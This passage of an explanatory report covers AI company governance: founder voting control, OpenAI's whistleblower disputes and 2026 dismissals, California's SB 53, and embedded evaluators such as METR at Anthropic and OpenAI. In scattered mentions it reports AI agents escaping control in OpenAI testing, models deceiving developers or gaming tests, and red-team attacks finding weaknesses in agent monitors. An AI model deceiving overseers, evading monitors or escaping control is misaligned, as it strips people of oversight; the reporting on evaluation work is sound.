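- Only holders of at least 3 percent of the stock can bring a derivative suit, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own leaders.

At the expected listing price of $135 a share, 3 percent of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. By comparison, a shareholder with $2 million of Anthropic stock can sue the company's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit.

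Stockholders who hold the stake required to sue must also overcome Texas law's presumption that directors of listed companies acted in good faith and on an informed basis. They must then prove that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. If SpaceX carelessly released a dangerous AI model and its share price collapsed, stockholders could not win by proving carelessness alone.

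SpaceX said that the rules on where and how stockholders can sue would make the application of Texas law more consistent. It acknowledged that they might discourage lawsuits or make them more expensive, and that a court might refuse to enforce some of the rules.

SpaceX stockholders will find it hard even to put a proposal to a vote, which Meta's stockholders do every year. Anyone who makes a proposal must have held at least $1 million of stock, or 3 percent of the voting shares, for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes on it. Musk has 82 percent of the votes, so nobody can meet that requirement without asking for his support.

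The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected to nearly all of this in a letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It asked SpaceX to drop the limits on lawsuits and to adopt one vote per share, or at least end the extra votes within seven years. The letter came less than a week after the date of the prospectus it criticised and three days before trading began, so SpaceX had little time to reconsider.

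### Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek

Some newer laboratories have given their founders similar power while still private. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports on its first large fundraising that year, her board vote outweighs the votes of all the other directors combined.

If Murati still has a weighted board vote, her control does not depend on having most of the stock. Dual-class shares let a founder choose the directors, but those directors might later turn against the founder. A weighted board vote would let Murati outvote them, so they could not fire her as OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman. The company is private, however, and later investors may have negotiated different terms.

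Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models, in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. In early 2025, journalists citing corporate records reported that he held about 84 percent of the company, which would let him control it without shares that carry extra votes.

Much less is public about how DeepSeek makes decisions. Ownership records can show who can appoint its directors, but not whether anyone reviews a model before release or how much influence the Chinese government has over the company. Liang could have nearly complete formal control and still have to follow an instruction from the state.

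| Company | Who has control | Votes | Part of the stock | Obstacle to dismissing the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 61% | about 13% | He can replace the board |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | about 52% | under 11% | The founders can replace the board if they agree |
| SpaceX | Musk | about 82% | about 46%, including restricted shares | He must consent |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, according to 2025 reports | More than all other directors combined on the board | Not public | She can outvote the board |
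| DeepSeek | Liang, according to 2025 reports | Not public | about 84% | He can probably replace the board |

### What investors gain and lose

Supporters of founder control usually argue that it lets a company make investments that take years to pay off, because stockholders who want higher profits next quarter can't replace the founder or force a sale. The argument has some force in AI, where companies spend heavily on research and data centres long before they know whether customers will pay for the results.

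Stock returns offer some support for this. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that technology companies listing with dual-class shares from 1980 onwards outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after they went public. Those with a single class underperformed them by 2.4 points. Dual-class listings have also become more common, making up 41 percent of new listings in the United States in 2025, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

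The figures show that dual-class shares have not generally been a disaster for people who buy at the listing, but the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes, because investors are eager to buy anyway, and those companies might have done just as well with one vote per share. A few exceptional successes can also raise an average a great deal.

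Three years is also too short to test the main objection, which concerns founders who stay in control for decades. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, covers a longer period. It found that dual-class companies started with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that the advantage faded over roughly six to nine years after listing.

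The advantage may fade because a founder's special knowledge is most valuable when a company is young and its product is unfamiliar. Later, other people learn the business, while the founder may lose interest or fail to adapt. Bebchuk and Kastiel make this point about Musk, who was 54 when SpaceX listed. An investor can think he is the best possible leader now and still doubt that he will be at 74 or 84. They add that even if he remains capable, he may not stay focused on the company, since he spent months away from Tesla while working on Twitter and then for the US government.

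Meta has been public since 2012 and Google since 2004, so both are well past the age at which the advantage disappears on average. An average can't show whether either company has the wrong leaders, and Zuckerberg's 79 percent support from outside voters suggests that most of them don't think Meta does. SpaceX is harder to place because it is new to the stock market but was founded in 2002, before Meta.

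A time limit on the extra votes would keep much of the early benefit and reduce the later risk. The Council of Institutional Investors favours switching to one vote per share seven years after listing, unless each class of stock votes to extend the arrangement. Market pressure might then return just before a long investment paid off, which is a real drawback for a company building technology over decades. But a successful founder could ask outside investors for more time, as chief executives without special shares always have to.

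Founders of listed companies have little reason to accept such a limit if investors will buy the stock without one. SpaceX raised a very large sum on terms that many institutional investors had publicly opposed. Bebchuk and Kastiel wrote for investors deciding how much to pay, and a lower price was the main way the market could have penalized Musk for his control.

### Harm that share prices leave out

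From the public's point of view, the best argument for founder control is that a founder can refuse profit. A founder with most of the votes could turn away the polluting bidder in Hart and Zingales's example. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin, or Musk could likewise delay a dangerous AI model without fearing that investors would replace them.

But their voting rights don't oblige them to. The same votes protect a founder who wants to release the model early, and nobody with a duty to a public mission can overrule that founder the way OpenAI's safety committee can overrule its chief executive. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the judgement of one or two people. Giving the votes to ordinary investors would spread that power, but the results at Meta suggest that most of them might not use it to restrain AI development.

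Stock returns can't show which arrangement is safer for the public. They measure owners' gains, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares. If someone used a model to attack hospitals and the company never had to pay for the damage, its share price might hardly move. A company that delayed the same model for safety might lose customers to a rival, which would reduce its stockholders' returns.

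Another limit of Ritter's data is that past returns would look the same even if founder-controlled companies were much more likely to cause an AI catastrophe. The data go back to 1980, but frontier AI companies have existed for only a small part of that time, and no listed company in the sample has caused a catastrophe with an AI model.

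## Employees who object, and the law that protects them

Stockholders and directors mostly learn about a dangerous model from the people who build and test it. Those employees see failed tests and skipped procedures as they happen and know enough to recognise a problem. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a recent example from a letter that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the models' release on schedule.

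An employee who gets such an answer has few safe ways to take the matter further. Confidentiality agreements forbid staff to share company information with outsiders. The agreements have a legitimate purpose, which is to keep the design of a frontier model from rivals and foreign governments, but they can also prevent staff from disclosing evidence that the model is dangerous.

Employees who resign on principle also stand to lose money. AI companies pay their staff partly in stock that vests, which means employees receive it in instalments, typically over four years, and forfeit the rest if they leave. Suppose a company promises an engineer $400,000 of stock and she resigns after one year. She gives up $300,000 at the original share price, or $3 million if the price has risen tenfold. Resigning therefore becomes more expensive as the company grows.

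The company can also dismiss her first. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could penalise people for criticising it even after they had left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, 2024) that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused could lose stock that had already vested, which most people would regard as earned pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

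Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not use that power, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

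OpenAI didn't have to cancel anyone's stock for the threat to work, and the secrecy rule stopped people from explaining why they were silent. OpenAI dropped the practice within days of the press report, which depended on someone being willing to risk a lot of money. No director, stockholder or court had ended it before then.

The company was already under pressure over safety that month after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, both resigned, as Gizmodo reported. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) covered the company's response. Staff still faced some obstacles to speaking after the company removed the contract term. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence,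 and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. Confidentiality agreements may explain why, but readers can't judge the accusation without those details.

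### The dismissals of October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the AI-evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

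OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not disclose what they were (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

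The researchers published their own account in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each of them answers a different accusation:

- Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had told him, in a conversation and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing the rules for it at the time.
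- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been using that access for recruiting, with permission, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported this within minutes.
- Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which means that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He says that directors and senior executives knew about these efforts, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

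OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that they were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. They also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique behind the Astra model.

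Neither side disputes that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, or that OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason for the dismissals. But the researchers don't accept that this was the real reason. Chan reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. It is also unclear whether METR had anything to do with the decision. Korbak says OpenAI told him that it did, but the company did not link the dismissals to METR in its reply to Forlini. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext for ending METR's work, but in November the company named METR as one of its embedded evaluators.

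OpenAI and the researchers who deny its accusations may disagree in good faith. Balesni acknowledges sharing documents with outsiders, so his defence depends on whether he removed enough from them and whether he was entitled to decide that himself. The disappearing messages can't settle the matter, because they are a common privacy setting and the deleted evidence might have supported either side. OpenAI has reason to worry about leaks, since police arrested one of its engineers the same month on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. But it has published no evidence against the three researchers, so outsiders have only its word that they broke clear rules.

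Similar disputes at OpenAI have ended in the same uncertainty. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, and had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo on poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. It also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed releasing AI erotica on ChatGPT, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

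The real reason for the dismissals matters a great deal to the people dismissed, but less to their former colleagues, who have to guess what is safe to do. Korbak and his co-authors asked OpenAI in their letter to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written guidance would help even if the company was right about all three people.

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and set a 13 November deadline for answers to their 11 sets of questions. Members of the minority party in Congress can publicly demand reasons, but their letter does not compel anyone to reply.

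### Whom California's law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, added a section on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. It protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. An engineer who works on advertising and sees an alarming test result would probably not qualify.

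To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the parts of the law that regulate AI developers. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The employee can be wrong about the danger, and a serious enough danger qualifies even if the company has broken no law. This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter.

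The law also limits who can receive the information. An employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists, outside researchers and independent evaluators are not on the list.

Developers may not retaliate against employees for making these reports or use a contract to stop employees from making them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. That last duty could matter more than the right to sue, because it gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive.

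An employee who sues must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can grant a temporary injunction early in the case and can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

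### Would SB 53 have protected the three researchers?

Korbak thinks he lost his job over his contact with METR. Based on what is public, SB 53 probably would not protect that contact, because METR is a private nonprofit with no government authority. Korbak might argue that his messages were part of an internal report because OpenAI had invited METR in, but that stretches the wording of the law. The messages to Greenblatt have even less protection.

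| Condition | What is known | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered employee | Korbak and Balesni very probably qualify, and Wang may too | Their formal duties |
| Eligible recipient | METR and Greenblatt don't seem to qualify, but the directors and executives Balesni spoke to might | Whether any of the three went to a government authority |
| Serious enough subject | All three worried that models were becoming harder to monitor | Whether they reported a specific danger, and when |
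| Link to the dismissal | OpenAI blames mishandled information | Which rules it says they broke, and whether those who decided knew of any protected report |

The researchers wrote their letter to the safety committee after they were dismissed, so it can't have caused the dismissal. To show that they were dismissed for reporting a concern, they would need an earlier report. They mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them. The memo would help their case considerably if one of them had used it to warn directors about a specific danger, but it would help OpenAI if it was a confidential document that one of them passed to an outsider.

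The unnamed employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring have a clearer claim to protection, because they took their concerns to people with authority inside the company. Nothing in Constantin's account suggests that OpenAI retaliated against them. The executives apparently just disagreed, and SB 53 does not require a company to act on its employees' warnings, even when they are right.

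The law best protects someone who reports quietly to a manager or the attorney general. It gives little protection to someone whose job is to work with outside experts, and it treats evaluators as outsiders even though AI companies are starting to give them access to internal systems.

A federal bill would widen the protection in some ways. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to the committee that handles labour law. It would cover contractors as well as employees, add members of Congress to the list of recipients, and provide for reinstatement and double back pay. It would not clearly protect disclosures to a private evaluator either. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Casar and his colleagues were still asking OpenAI for a voluntary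 promise in late October, which suggests they didn't think federal law already gave its staff this protection.

### Resigning in protest or staying to object

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he said AI companies were racing towards systems that improve themselves and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its alignment methods, stayed at the company, although he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and he promised outside evaluators permanent access like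 an employee's.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. It had paused some of its work on Astra in August, though this doesn't address Robinson's complaint about its culture.

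Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that others should follow them in his essay of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees who leave stop helping to build the technology and stop lending the company a reputation for caution, and managers can no longer threaten their jobs. If enough skilled people left, the company might also have to slow down.

The three dismissed researchers reach the opposite conclusion, even though staying at OpenAI ended badly for them. They wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission. An employee's information goes out of date soon after they resign, and the company may replace them with someone less likely to object. But people who stay on these grounds can always find another reason to wait, particularly if their stock hasn't vested.

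Whether an employee who objects should stay or resign depends partly on what they can do inside the company. A researcher who can get a test repeated or take a warning to the safety committee loses that influence by leaving. If managers have stopped listening, the researcher gives up much less and may be more useful to a regulator. Resignations have drawn attention and public replies, but it is hard to show that any of them changed a decision. Amodei's call for a slowdown came soon after Coxon's resignation, but he may have planned it long before.

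Employees can also object together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 of the signatories, roughly a third, were from OpenAI, and Wang coined the term "pacing".

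A company can dismiss one critic far more easily than 394, so a joint letter protects its signatories better than most laws could. The signatories of this letter also took on relatively little, because they wanted the government to act on all companies at once and did not threaten to stop work at their own. In September the heads of several of those companies publicly supported a slower pace, so the signatories had not departed far from their employers' views.

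### Objectors who own stock

Employees can learn what a company's leaders are doing and can ask for reasons. Whether their objections hold leaders accountable depends on what consequences employees can impose and what they would use them for. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave together, but they did so to bring back the chief executive. Anthropic's employees now have a formal say in a few matters through their Class E stock.

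Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a challenge to an important decision should come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on that decision going ahead. They compare the protection such a person needs with Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker can pull to stop the production line without being punished. Few employees with stock have this financial independence. Pulling the cord delays some cars, but an AI researcher who stops a release might reduce the savings of everyone at the company, and colleagues may resent that even if managers don't.

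Some employees act against their financial interests. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his stock, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* although a slower pace could reduce the value of theirs. A stock market listing may also make objecting easier, because employees who have sold their vested shares have less to lose. But those who still own a lot of stock have a reason to doubt weak evidence of danger, and evidence from new AI systems is often weak. Their pressure is therefore least reliable when caution would be expensive for the company.

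An employee's warning has more force if it reaches someone who can act on it and owns no stock in the company. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The suit relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, not the whistleblower provisions, and no court has tested its allegations yet. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. Employees who worked on those tests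 may know the details, and SB 53 lets those with safety duties take evidence of a catastrophic danger directly to the attorney general.

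## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside organisations whose staff work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and data, to assess its risks. Employees also know what happens inside the company, but most own its stock and all can lose their jobs. Embedded evaluators are supposed to have the same knowledge without these conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026. METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in, takes part in both.

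Dario Amodei proposed in September that every frontier AI company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and the finished models.

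Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wanted outsiders to do this. It can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators can see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own stock in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

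### Terms at the two companies

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work.

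| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Depends on what each has agreed with OpenAI |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including of unreleased models and the pace of research | Agreed separately with each |
| Funding | METR took no payment for its November assessment, but used Anthropic's models free | Not reported |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
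| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | OpenAI can require it for confidential information |
| Delay | No such right reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Termination | No fixed term reported | Not reported |

The terms on funding and termination matter most when an evaluator has bad news to report. METR is fairly well protected financially. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It is less well protected against losing its access. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

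Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Both companies have used outside testers before. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and in July 2026 Apollo Research compared the model GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessors for signs of strategic deception (*Apollo Research's Scheming research*). Those tests cover a particular model shortly before its release. An evaluator inside the company can also examine how the company supervises the models it already uses. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor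 its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result, and METR published the work in October.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

In its most ambitious assessment, METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next one faster, directors, evaluators and regulators have less time to react.

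The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, so most of it came before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The evaluators interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one.

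*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly grade the result, and applies less to open-ended work.

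| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and of statistical assumptions, which is why the other estimates vary so widely. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look larger than it was. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

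METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Setting up experiments faster may not speed up research by the same amount, because the experiments may still wait weeks for a computer to run them and may fail.

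Inside access changed the answer, because the unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

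Redaction had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for that reason. As the Responsible Scaling Officer, he shares the final say on Risk Reports, so he was defending limits on a review of his own work.

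The reason is still serious, because anyone who fears that AI development is moving too fast should hesitate to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the same rule allows Anthropic to withhold the best evidence that development is moving too fast, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material was dangerous to share. That material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

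One alternative is to show the full evidence to someone with public authority. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government body would also have to keep the material secret, but the company could not choose what that body saw.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about relying on private judgement six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argued that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests. Outside researchers can't improve the methods if they can't see the evidence behind an evaluator's opinion.

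### The August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company, AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR also received a private version with a central estimate of just under twice as fast, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up was more than twofold.

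METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public wording, "less than two", was literally true of that number, but a reader might imagine 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, reading the policy alongside METR's November assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

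Anthropic's August figure, however, compares research with AI to research without it, while METR's November estimate compares current progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If progress is now 2 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). METR's central estimates therefore don't show that AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, though they are uncertain enough that it may have.

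On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report was wrong. METR's review probably influenced the filing, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to describe its risks accurately.

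Anthropic had responded to METR's criticism before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for planned changes, which it expected Anthropic to make in the public report. In both cases Anthropic changed what it told the public about its risks, but neither case shows that METR can change what the company builds or when. Anthropic did slow some of its training in 2026 to improve safety, but it had reported this by September, after security incidents involving its own models and before METR's November findings.

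### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government officials who work full time in the offices of large banks. The two jobs look similar from day to day, but METR lacks the legal powers over Anthropic that an American examiner's agency has over a bank.

| Power | Bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get information | Can examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Anthropic could refuse individual requests |
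| Stop an activity | Can order a bank to end an unsafe practice | None |
| Restrict money | Can block dividends or require more capital | None |
| Punish | Can impose fines and remove executives | None |
| Close the business | Can withdraw its licence | None |
| Stay in the building | The bank can't send examiners away | Rests on an agreement with Anthropic |
| Publish findings | Examination reports are normally confidential | Can publish, subject to redaction |

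METR has an advantage only in the last row. Bank examiners rarely need to publish because they can act on what they find. METR can act only by informing other people, so redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

Gyges concluded in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. One objection is METR's small size. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, nearly 900 for each embedded evaluator. Another is METR's closeness to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with very similar ties to a company would normally have to withdraw from auditing it.

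METR's November reports are some evidence against the charge that evaluators are too close to the companies they evaluate, since METR published findings that embarrassed Anthropic days before the listing. But METR had no authority to make Anthropic act on the reports, and could only have published another if the company had ignored them.

Bank supervision also depends on settled measures. A supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a published minimum and step in when it falls short. Cotra objects that nobody has an equivalent number for the risk of losing control of an AI system. If METR had the power to stop a model, it would often have to use that power based on evidence that reasonable experts interpret differently.

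### Gadinis on rules, decisions and monitoring

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that Anthropic's governance structure can protect its mission but can't fulfil it. In *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), he proposes that a company also set its own principles on a contested question, apply them openly to concrete decisions, and monitor and report its failures. He calls this "corporate ordering" and intends it to work before there is law on the question.

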